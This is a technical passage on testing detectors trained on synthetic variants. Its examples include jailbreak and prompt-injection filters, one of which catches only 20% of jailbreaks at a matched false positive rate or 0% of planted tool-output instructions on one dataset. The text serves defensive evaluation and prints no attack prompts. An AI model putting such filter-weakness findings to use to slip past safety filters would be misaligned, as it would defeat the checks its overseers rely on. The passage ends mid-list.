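Variants of the same seed have a lot in common, so each new one adds less information than a new seed would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They estimate how many independent samples the data are worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of seeds, $m$ is the number of variants per seed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two variants of the same seed. The denominator is called the design effect. With 500 seeds, 20 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.5 = 10.5$, so the 10,000 examples carry about as much information as 950 independent ones.

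The table shows what 10,000 examples are worth for other numbers of seeds and other correlations.

| Seeds | Variants per seed | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 9,091 | 6,667 | 5,263 |
| 500 | 20 | 3,448 | 952 | 552 |
| 50 | 200 | 478 | 100 | 56 |

The effective number of independent samples can't exceed $n/\rho$, however many variants the generator makes. With 500 seeds and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 1,000. Twenty variants per seed already give 952, so unlimited further variants would add fewer than 50, while 50 more seeds with 20 variants each would add about 95.

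The formula is exact for the precision of an average if the seeds are unrelated and each has the same number of equally correlated variants. Recall is such an average, because each malicious file counts as 1 if the detector catches it and 0 if it doesn't. If a detector catches 80% of the 10,000 variants in the example, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Treating the variants as independent would give 0.8 percentage points.

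The formula is only a guide for learning, because training doesn't compute an average and the correlation depends on what the detector is learning. Twenty disguised copies of one program all contain the same malicious behaviour, so the detector learns little more about behaviour from them than from one copy. It may still learn more about obfuscation, since the copies may contain 20 quite different disguises.

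Unrelated seeds also become related if one generator disguises them all. Suppose we want to estimate an average over all generators and have 10,000 examples from one of them. If every pair of these examples has a correlation of just 0.1, they are equivalent to about 10 independent samples, according to the formula with $n = 1$.

Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case in a public collection of jailbreaks. In one of its twelve families, all the prompts contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. They built a replacement with 850 distinct requests. This made the seed requests much more diverse, but all 850 prompts still used the same attack construction.

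### Multiplying a few observed jailbreaks

One seed can sometimes help far more than the formula suggests. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a company could adapt a prompt filter after seeing a new jailbreak. Some of them work at Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude.

One study tested a defence against six jailbreak strategies, giving it as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per strategy, keeping the example's style but changing the harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned a filter on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from real users. Averaged over three chatbots, this reduced the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for the observed strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions that were absent from training.

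They also tested the effect of variety separately from that of volume. When they generated fewer variants, they repeated examples until the training set was as large as it would have been with 1,000 variants per strategy. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against a filter trained on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, and about 1.3% of the time against one trained on the full set of variants. These rates combine the observed and modified strategies.

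According to the formula, variants of one seed with a correlation of 0.5 are together worth at most two independent samples. The variants here were worth more, probably because they weren't just reworded copies. The language model drew on its own training to apply each strategy to new requests, and the filter had already learned to recognise many harmful prompts. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues' generator needed about 1,000 human attacks before its output helped on both later rounds.

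How much the variants helped also depended on the defence. Filters based on text patterns, or on a simple classifier of numerical summaries of the prompts, only roughly halved attack success rates when given the full set of variants. A pattern can match many prompts written in one style but fail when the style changes slightly.

Every test attack used one of the six observed strategies or a modification of it, so the results don't show how the filter would handle an entirely new strategy. The language model sometimes wrote a harmless request, such as one for a neighbourhood warning device, in the style of a jailbreak. Labelling such prompts as attacks could teach a filter to block harmless requests.

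The fine-tuned filter only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they took the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection.

### Synthetic prompts that cover too little

More recent work on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a language model processes, shows that narrow synthetic data can transfer poorly. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector that monitors certain parts of a model's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly the model uses each part of its input. The researchers chose those parts using synthetic data from GPT-4. The detector's AUROC was 0.97 on simple single-turn prompts but 0.57, close to guessing, on a benchmark of agents that use tools.

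A different classifier for the attention patterns, fitted to the same synthetic data, raised AUROC by 0.05 on that agent benchmark and by 0.11 on another, but lowered it by 0.02 and 0.05 on two other datasets. A better classifier can evidently recover some of the loss, though the synthetic examples probably lacked much of what distinguishes attacks on agents.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a similar failure in a prompt filter. An early version did well on data like its training set, but its F1 score was only 0.46 on a dataset it had not trained on. The developers added prompts with more languages, more attack techniques and subtler injections. They concluded that this diversity mattered more than stronger regularisation, which raised the F1 score by only 0.048 without new data. The comparison is weak evidence because the test set had only 50 prompts, all written by a language model, so a few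 prompts could account for the difference.

### Training on many rewriting tools

Tools that reword machine-written text offer a test of generator diversity with products people use. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 of these tools. All three work at Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of machine-written text, and they were testing their own model.

They sorted the tools into three tiers by the quality of their output and used only the eight best to make training data:

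1. They collected human-written educational web pages and had language models write a counterpart to each, matching its topic and length.
2. They ran both the human and the machine-written texts through the rewriting tools.
3. They kept the original labels, so a human text reworded by a tool still counted as human.
4. They split the results into pieces of about 300 words and added them to the training set.

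Subscription limits kept the amount of rewritten text small. It made up 0.68% of the dataset, so the researchers repeated it 18 times. If 0.68% is the share before repetition, rewritten text made up about 11% of the training examples.

The next table compares four versions of the detector on student essays. In the first results column, each detector's threshold is set to give a 5% false positive rate. The other two columns use the default threshold.

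| Rewritten text in training | Rewritten machine text caught, 5% false positives | Rewritten machine text caught, default threshold | Human text flagged, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Eight best tools, machine text only | 96.8% | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| Eight best tools, both classes | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.4% |
| All tools, both classes | 98.9% | 98.9% | 6.0% |

Training on the eight best tools raises recall by only 2.5 points when the false positive rate is held constant. The apparent gain at the default threshold is 24 points, but false positives also become more than ten times as common, so most of that gain comes from the detector flagging more text overall.

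Masrour and colleagues left out the weaker tools because including them raised the false positive rate from 3.4% to 6.0%. But when thresholds were set for 5% false positives, the detector trained on all the tools did slightly better, by an amount within the margin of error. A higher threshold might therefore have been enough to fix the false positive rate. However, 5% is a lenient limit for accusing students of cheating, and the ranking could change at 1% or 0.1%.

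Rewriting human text as well as machine text raised recall from 96.8% to 98.3% at the 5% rate. This is consistent with rewritten copies of both classes stopping a detector from treating marks left by the rewriting tools as evidence of machine authorship, but the gain is small relative to the margins of error.

#### Tools absent from training

The paper describes the detector as robust to tools it had not trained on, but it gives no separate score for them. The closest test used a new rewriting tool that the researchers built to fool their detector. They fine-tuned a language model on pairs of original and rewritten texts in which the rewrite had got past the detector. The detector caught 93.2% of the new tool's output at the default threshold and all of it at the threshold for 5% false positives. But the fine-tuning examples came from the eight best tools, so the new tool's output probably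 resembled text the detector had trained on.

The detector trained without any rewritten text already caught 95.7% of it. It was trained on the output of many language models, and some of the rewriting tools are also language models. The variety of ordinary machine-written text in its training data may therefore explain most of its ability to detect rewritten text.

Detectors trained on a single language model's output often do worse on text from other sources. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on answers from either ChatGPT or Mistral-7B, a smaller model. The fine-tuned neural networks had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on text like their training data, but all of them did worse on the other dataset. No detector in the study remained reliable when both the language model and the subject matter changed.

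### More generators or more examples

A fair test of generator diversity keeps the total number of examples fixed. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) trained fake-speech detectors on the output of up to 16 generators and tested them on ten other datasets. With the total fixed at 40,000 samples, training on 2,500 from each of the 16 generators worked better than training on 40,000 from one.

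They found a similar benefit from using more sources, meaning collections of real speech from which the generators made fakes. Training on an eighth of the data from each of eight sources worked better than training on all the data from one. Each source supplied both genuine recordings and seeds for the fakes, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of diverse seeds from that of diverse genuine recordings.

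Adding sources consistently lowered the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. Adding generators mainly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and affected the equal error rate less consistently. Some of the gain from adding generators may therefore have come from scores shifting to the correct side of 0.5, and an engineer could get that part of the gain by choosing a new threshold instead.

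Large datasets can also outweigh small ones when they are combined. Huang, Mao and Qian pooled 12 datasets with 6,400 hours of speech and limited how many fakes each combination of source and generator could contribute.

| Training data | Hours | Average equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, no balancing | 6,400 | 3.29% |
| At most 100 fakes per combination | 40 | 3.43% |
| At most 500 | 200 | 2.77% |
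| At most 2,500 | 800 | 2.69% |
| At most 12,500 | 2,900 | 2.72% |
| Everything, with small groups drawn more often | 6,400 | 2.34% |

Training on a balanced 3% of the data worked better than training on all of it without balancing. Using all the data but sampling small groups more often worked better still, so the extra recordings were useful once the largest groups stopped dominating. Two of the ten test sets in these averages resemble the training data, but most of the improvement came from the other eight.

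### Searching one generator for difficult examples

Engineers can search for unusual output from a generator they already have instead of adding new ones. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers usually run such generators with standard settings, so they collect only some of the kinds of images the generators can produce.

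Cao and colleagues added a small set of adjustable parameters to the generator and trained them to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log(1-p(x'))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \gamma(x')-\gamma(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $x'$ is an image from the adjusted generator, $x$ is the original generator's image from the same prompt and random noise, and $p$ is the detector's estimated probability that an image is fake. The first term is small when the detector wrongly classifies $x'$ as a photograph. The second is small when $x'$ still looks like $x$, as measured by the visual features $\gamma$ that a separate network extracts. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

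They made 20,000 images this way and trained the detector further on a mix of these images, new photographs, and the original training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on fakes and its accuracy on real images, so random guessing scores 50%. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the detector's balanced accuracy rose 14.6 points, from 63.5% to 78.1%. A second round against the improved detector added 1.3 points, and a third added 0.7.

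Simply adding more generated images doesn't explain the gain. The next table shows averages over five of the benchmarks for different kinds of additional training images.

| Additional training images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Ordinary output of the same generator | 67.5% |
| Ordinary output with adversarial changes to its pixels | 70.6% |
| Output with adversarial changes during generation | 70.2% |
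| Output of the adjusted generator | 76.0% |

Realism also helped. Without the penalty for straying from the original image, accuracy across the seven benchmarks fell from 78.1% to 74.7%. Splitting the same number of images between two generators raised accuracy from 78.1% to 78.9%, and splitting them among three raised it to 80.2%. Doubling the number of images from one generator to 40,000 added only 0.8 points. All three generators were versions of Stable Diffusion, so generators with less in common might help more.

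The detector failed completely on some generators, which the averages don't show. Its balanced accuracy on images from BigGAN, an older kind of generator, was 50.0% before the extra training and 49.4% afterwards. On one benchmark, it also stayed slightly below 50% for DALL·E 2 and Adobe Firefly. Cao and colleagues found that the BigGAN images formed a separate cluster in the detector's internal representation, far from the difficult images they had added. A detector based on a stronger pretrained network improved from 80.2% to 95.0% on BigGAN.

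These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on all the datasets, apparently including the test benchmarks.

### Training generators on their own output

Repeatedly retraining a generator on its own images produces new examples but no new information about real attacks. Yadav and Ross (2025), in *A Multi-domain Image Translative Diffusion StyleGAN for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, tested how this affects detectors that protect iris scanners from fakes such as printed eyes and patterned contact lenses. They trained a generator on real images, then trained a second one only on the first one's output, and continued this way for five generations. They trained each detector on real images plus synthetic images from one generation.

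The table shows two neural networks' recall on a separate dataset at a 1% false positive rate. The figures for generations 2 to 5 are the generation 1 result plus the reported changes, assuming these are percentage points of recall at the same false positive rate. The Fréchet inception distance compares the statistics of synthetic and real images, and a lower value means they are more alike.

| Synthetic images added | Fréchet inception distance | Recall, VGG-19 | Recall, D-NetPAD |
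|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| Generation 1 | 19.7 | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| Generation 2 | 20.4 | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Generation 3 | 31.6 | 75.2% | 74.3% |
| Generation 4 | 49.3 | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| Generation 5 | 80.7 | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The third generation was the most useful, even though its images were clearly less realistic than those of the first two. Slight distortions may have added useful variety, but the improvement could also be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs. By the fifth generation, both detectors did worse than without synthetic images. Yadav and Ross attribute the decline to errors that accumulate across generations.

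Even the first generation's effect depended on the detector. With a smaller set of real training images, adding synthetic ones raised D-NetPAD's recall on the same test set from 21.0% to 53.0% but cut VGG-19's from 27.4% to 15.0%.

### Diversity of benign material

Detectors also need varied harmless examples, because varied attacks don't teach them which unusual inputs are harmless. The training data for *JavelinGuard* (2025), apparently a commercial prompt filter, therefore includes harmless prompts that share keywords with attacks, and 75,250 of its 120,021 prompts are safe. Image detectors similarly need varied real photographs, because modern phones process images heavily and may leave traces that a detector confuses with signs of AI generation. According to *LAION-Mobile* (2026), earlier collections for testing this had at most about 1,000 photographs from a handful of devices.

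Diverse real images can make up for having only one generator. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a face-deepfake detector trained on 25,000 real images from 50 sources and an equal number of fakes made from them with one generic blending method. Its average AUROC was 91.3%, higher than that of detectors trained on a standard set of actual deepfakes. Most of the benefit came from the first 5,000 or so real images. The method probably works because many deepfakes also contain a face blended into another picture, so it may not help with images generated from scratch.

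*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), which presents a detector for several kinds of image forgery, added about 14 million samples from ScaleDF, a collection of real images and fakes made by 102 methods, to an existing 2.3 million face forgery samples. Performance on deepfakes fell by 4.9% in relative terms. The new samples made up about 86% of the enlarged deepfake data, so even a collection with many generators may do harm if it greatly outnumbers the other data.

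## Measuring the trade-off on held-out data

Engineers can judge these training choices only by testing the detector on held-out data, and the result depends heavily on what they held out. If the test files are new but come from the same generator, a detector that has learned only that generator's artifacts will pass. To distinguish it from a detector that can recognize its targets despite obfuscation, engineers need several tests, each using data less like the training data than the last.

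### Splitting by seed

All variants of a seed have to stay on the same side of the split. Suppose a generator makes 20 variants of each of 500 seeds, and engineers put a random 80% of the 10,000 variants in the training set and the rest in the test set. The chance that a given test variant has no other variant of its seed in the training set is about $0.2^{19}$, or 1 in 19 trillion. Even with two variants per seed, 80% of the test variants would have a counterpart in the training set. The detector could then do well by recognising programs it has already seen, a problem called seed leakage.

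Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured the effect of a more direct leak. They fine-tuned a language model to find vulnerable code in three public datasets, then repeated the training with part of the test set added. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rose almost linearly as they leaked more. A variant reveals less than an exact copy, but a random split leaks variants of nearly every seed.

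The safe approach is to split the seeds before running the generator. Each unmodified seed belongs in the same split as its variants, and the same rule applies to benign seeds.

Different seeds can also be related. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, a study of how researchers test Android malware detectors, warn that training on one member of a malware family may be enough to identify many others. Near-identical packages from one campaign, such as those on PyPI, therefore belong on the same side of the split too. Public collections can also overlap. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B*, tested their company's image detector on seven public benchmarks and found that two of them shared 88,000 records with the same filename and label.

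Holding out entire malware families is a stricter test, but it measures only how well a detector handles new families. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that their industry partners still see old malware circulating years after it first appeared. A test with only new families would therefore underestimate how well a detector does on the mix of old and new malware in circulation.

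### Six tests that hold out more and more

The table lists six tests in order of how much they hold out. Recall on each test is compared with the row above, except for the test on new seeds, which is compared with recall on the disguised training examples.

| Test | Disguised malware in the test set | Likely meaning of a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | New seeds, disguised by the training generator to fool the original detector | The detector memorised its training examples |
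| Re-optimised attacks | The same seeds, disguised by the same generator to fool the retrained detector | Retraining moved the weak spots without removing them |
| Unseen transformations | Output of the same generator, using edits withheld from training | The detector learned particular edits |
| Unseen generator | Output of a program that played no part in training | The detector relied on the first generator's marks or its way of choosing edits |
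| Unseen source | Seeds and benign files from another collection, disguised by the unseen generator | The detector learned how engineers collected the original data |
| Later real attacks | Malware that appeared after all the training data | Attackers use malware or disguises that the training data don't represent |

Re-optimising the attacks is essential when the generator is guided, because retraining the detector changes which disguises work. Arp and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker targets the deployed system specifically, and testing with full knowledge of the detector where possible. The later tests with synthetic disguises should also aim each attack at the detector under test. An unguided generator ignores the detector, so its first two tests are the same.

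An attacker with full knowledge of the detector isn't always the most dangerous. Bostani and colleagues found that neural networks trained on PGD examples usually resisted EvadeDroid less well than they resisted PK-Greedy, even though PK-Greedy has full knowledge of the detector and EvadeDroid uses only its decisions. The two attacks can make different edits, and the edits available may matter more than knowledge of the detector. Bostani and colleagues therefore recommend testing against both kinds of attacker.

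One withheld transformation or generator is a small sample, so engineers should rotate which one they leave out, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with packers. Recall could also drop on an unseen generator because its examples are harder to detect. The baseline detector's result helps distinguish this from overfitting, because a harder test should usually lower the baseline's recall too.

Engineers can check for generator marks more directly by running plain files through the generator with every disguise switched off, so that it only reads each file and writes it out again. If the detector's scores rise, the detector is reacting to marks left by the generator. This check would immediately expose the problem with the script that adds an empty comment line to every file.

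Of the six kinds of test, testing on later real attacks is closest to actual use. The two periods of PyPI uploads and the later rounds of human attacks on language models, both described earlier, are examples, although crowdworkers wrote the human attacks. A drop in performance is hard to explain, though, because malware, disguises and benign software all change at once.

Engineers also need to test the detector on plain malware, to measure how much the augmentation reduces detection there, and on obfuscated benign files, to see whose files will be falsely flagged. The benign files should include output from the training generator, the unseen generator and ordinary commercial tools, because a detector may have learned to clear benign files with one tool's traces and still flag all the others.

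### An invented set of results

Suppose engineers test a baseline detector and two augmented ones. Detector A has learned to detect malware despite obfuscation, and detector B has mostly learned to recognize its generator's output. Each detector has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of the benign files, and 5% of the benign files are obfuscated. The figures are recall in percent, except in the last row.

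| Test | Baseline | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain malware | 94 | 93 | 88 |
| New seeds | 30 | 86 | 97 |
| Re-optimised attacks | 30 | 78 | 71 |
| Unseen transformations | 36 | 75 | 55 |
| Unseen generator | 42 | 74 | 40 |
| Unseen source | 35 | 62 | 33 |
| Later real attacks | 58 | 68 | 55 |
| Obfuscated benign files flagged | 4 | 3 | 17 |

Detector B beats detector A by 11 points on new seeds, so an engineer who ran only that test would choose B. B's advantage disappears when the generator attacks each detector afresh. Its recall then falls by another 16 points on unseen transformations and by 15 on the unseen generator, where it does slightly worse than the baseline.

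Detector A scores 12 points lower on the unseen source than on the unseen generator. The baseline drops by 7 points, so much of A's drop probably comes from the new source being harder. A's advantage over the baseline shrinks to 10 points on later real attacks, partly because many real attackers use little obfuscation, so the baseline catches more of their malware.

The last row helps explain why detector B catches less plain malware. Obfuscated benign files account for 0.85 percentage points (17% of 5%) of its permitted 1% false positive rate, which raises its threshold.

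Whether a loss on plain malware is acceptable depends on how common disguises are. If augmentation raises recall on disguised malware by $G$ points and lowers it on plain malware by $L$ points, overall recall improves when the disguised share $p$ of malware satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

For detector A and the unseen generator, $L = 1$ and $G = 32$, so augmentation is worthwhile once more than 3% of malware is disguised. For detector B and the unseen generator, augmentation is never worthwhile because $G$ is negative. If every attacker used B's training generator, $G$ would be 41 and $L$ would be 6, and the break-even share would be 13%. This calculation treats all missed malware as equally harmful.

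### Relative robustness

A gain of 20 points means something different for a detector that already stops 75% of attacks than for one that stops 10%. Bostani and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_{\text{hardened}} - R_{\text{baseline}}}{100 - R_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of attacked samples that a detector classifies correctly. On re-optimised attacks, detector A has a relative robustness of $(78-30)/(100-30) = 69\%$, so it stops 69% of the attacks that got past the baseline, net of any new failures. On the unseen generator, relative robustness is 55% for detector A and −3% for detector B.

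The choice of measure can change which result looks better. In tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on realistic examples produced a larger percentage-point gain for offensive tweets (from 11.6% to 43.2%) than for Windows malware (from 76.3% to 95.2%), but relative robustness was higher for malware (80%) than for tweets (36%).

Relative robustness should not replace the original figures. A rise from 0% to 50% and a rise from 90% to 95% both score 50%, but the first detector still misses half of all attacks. The measure is also unstable when baseline accuracy is very high. If accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, relative robustness is −50%.

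The measured detection rate also depends on which samples are attacked. Researchers often start attacks only from malware that the detector catches undisguised, as Bostani and colleagues did. If a detector catches 60% of undisguised malware and 90% of attacks starting from those samples fail, it catches only 54% of all the malware, because the other 40% evades it without a disguise. The invented results therefore count every malicious sample, including those that a detector misses undisguised.

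### Thresholds, tuning data and paired comparisons

Every comparison so far assumes that the detectors have the same false positive rate. Engineers set each threshold using benign files kept out of both training and the final test, so the rate on new files will differ somewhat from the target. The table shows how much it can differ by chance for a target of 0.1%, even if all the files come from the same source.

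| Benign files used to set the threshold | Files allowed above it | Likely false positive rate on new files (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

With 1,000 files, two detectors with the same nominal false positive rate could easily have actual rates that differ by a factor of ten. Engineers should therefore also report each detector's actual rate on the test data. They can add the recall at a threshold matched on the test data, as long as they label it as calculated after the fact. Selvarajan and colleagues do this for their image detector and warn that such figures don't validate a threshold for deployment.

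Engineers can also use the data for choosing thresholds to make other choices, such as the adversarial fraction and when to stop training. These tuning data need their own seeds and, ideally, their own generator. If engineers try ten adversarial fractions and keep the one that does best against the "unseen" generator, that generator has influenced the detector and no longer counts as unseen. With three generators, engineers can use one for training, another for tuning and the third only for the final test.

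Using test data too early is a common mistake. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers and found at least partial data snooping in 73% of them. Data snooping means training a model or making design choices with information that would be unavailable in practice. It can happen during data preparation, for instance if researchers calculate word frequencies on the entire dataset before splitting it. Evertz and colleagues later reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and reported data leakage in 57%.

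Evaluations should also test detectors on the same malware, because a paired comparison can reveal smaller differences. Suppose one detector catches 150 of 200 disguised programs and another catches 140. If they were tested on different programs, the five-point difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If they were tested on the same programs and disagreed on only 14, with the first detector catching 12 of those and the second catching 2, the margin would be under 4 points. For these paired results, McNemar's test, used earlier for the Python packages, gives $p = 0.01$.

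Re-optimised attacks produce a different file for each detector, but engineers can still pair the results by seed. If each seed has several variants, they can estimate the uncertainty in the difference in recall by resampling. They draw seeds at random with replacement, include all the variants of each drawn seed, and recalculate the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval that accounts for variants of the same seed being related. Researchers should publish the decision on every sample, because none of this can be done with totals alone. Selvarajan and colleagues, for example, could not run a paired test against other detectors because they lacked matching predictions.

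Randomness in training can also affect the results. Bostani and colleagues trained a decision tree on PGD attacks with limits of 50, 55 and 60 changed features, and its accuracy under attack was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2%, respectively. There is no obvious reason why a limit of 55 should do so much worse than 50 or 60. They found that the F1 score can vary between runs even with the same model and limit. For large studies, they recommend fixing the random choices in training so that others can reproduce the results. Fixing these choices doesn't show how much a result depends on them, so a final comparison of two or three detectors should include several training runs of each.

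### Holding out the data source

Arp and colleagues found at least partial sampling bias in 90% of the papers they reviewed, and they demonstrated one form of it with two datasets of Android apps. Both datasets contained the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese markets in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. Between the first dataset and the second, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for one detector and from 88.3% to 73.4% for another. The first detector had partly learned where apps came from, since the web address of Google Play was among its five strongest signs that an app was benign.

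Chow and colleagues tested the effect in both directions, using samples from Google Play and from other markets. DREBIN, a linear detector, had an F1 score of 0.776 when they trained and tested it on Google Play apps, but 0.265 when they tested it on the other markets. When they took benign apps from one source and malware from the other, the score rose to 0.899, but it fell to 0.082 when they swapped the sources at test time. Three other detectors showed the same pattern. A fourth, MalScan, scored slightly lower with the mixed sources than with Google Play alone (0.814 against 0.841), but its score also fell after the swap, to 0.080.

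The packer swap described earlier had the same effect. Chow and colleagues recommend taking both classes from the same market and reporting results for each market separately. A pooled score mostly reflects the market with the most apps.

#### Leaving out one prompt dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, is the most detailed study of this problem for prompt filters. It combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The benign ones include ordinary questions and business emails.

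The main detector is a linear classifier that uses a chatbot's internal activations as features. Fomin first tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Each part mixes prompts from all the datasets. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training a new detector on the others and testing it on the held-out one. For this second test, Fomin merged a dataset of 114 prompts into a larger one with the same format, leaving 17 datasets.

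| Chatbot supplying the activations | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, though the rounded figures for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9. The datasets' official test sets didn't reveal the problem because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. With Llama, AUROC on these test sets was 0.997.

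The averages hide large differences between datasets. With Llama, holding out an entire dataset lowered accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1% in one case but only from 97.9% to 96.7% in another. The detector caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool outputs, recall was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. A good average is therefore little help in predicting how well a filter will work on a particular company's traffic.

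Some of the gap in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculated it. The figure pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors, so it compares malicious prompts scored by one detector with benign prompts scored by another. If the detectors' scores aren't on the same scale, pooled AUROC falls even if each detector ranks the prompts in its own dataset well. An operator using a single threshold would still have a related problem, because the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the datasets.

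Matching the false positive rate also reverses the detector's advantage over PromptGuard 2, a prompt filter from Meta. At its default threshold, Fomin's detector caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, while PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% and flagged 0.4%. With its threshold raised to give the same 0.4% rate, Fomin's detector caught 20.4% of jailbreaks.

#### Looking for shortcuts

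Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so anything that identifies one of them also reveals the label. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using a different set of features, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18. On five datasets with a more even mixture of malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was also 12.5 points lower when Fomin held out the dataset, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop.

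The second set of features comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into a much longer list of values, nearly all zero for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. To find features whose usefulness depends on a single dataset, Fomin calculated each one's coefficient retention:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

The weight of feature $j$ is $w_j$ in a detector trained on all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ in one trained without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is the smallest value of $w_j^{(-i)}/w_j$ across the datasets. If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data, 1.8 without one dataset and 0.3 without another, its retention is $0.3/2.0 = 0.15$. A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing, and a negative value means removing at least one dataset changes the feature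 from evidence of malice to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that standard, 28% of Llama's 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts, as were 44% of Gemma's. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were clearly more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones, so comparing those frequencies would not have exposed them. A feature can also have low retention because it detects a sign of a genuine attack that appears in only one dataset.

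Removing all 14 shortcuts lowered the detector's average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

#### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven ways of making the detector depend less on the datasets, the last with Gemma and the others with Llama.

| Remedy | Change in overall held-out result, percentage points |
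|---|---|
| Learn features from which a second model can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
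| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. The first is called "adversarial training" in the paper's abstract, but its adversary is a model that predicts the source dataset, not an attacker who disguises prompts.

Removing 16 random directions, instead of the dataset-identifying ones removed in the second remedy, changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset evidently also help to identify attacks. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin regards this as evidence that the two kinds of information overlap, but not as proof of what causes the gap. All seven remedies used the existing prompts, so the study doesn't show whether more varied training data would help.

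The held-out results also depend on which datasets are chosen. If two of them were built the same way, holding out one is too easy a test. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, so some benign prompts in a held-out dataset were also in the training data. Removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap.

Fomin stresses above all that the test does not measure resistance to adaptive attackers. The prompts are fixed, and nobody rewrote them to fool the detector under test. A detector could do equally well on every held-out dataset and still fail against re-optimised attacks, so it needs to be tested on both.

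### Testing on later malware

Random splits also let a detector train on samples newer than the ones it is tested on. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Under ten-fold cross-validation, two published detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. Training them on the 2014 apps and testing them on the later ones lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32.

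They give three rules for a realistic test:

1. All training samples must be older than all test samples.
2. Benign and malicious samples in each test period must come from the same period.
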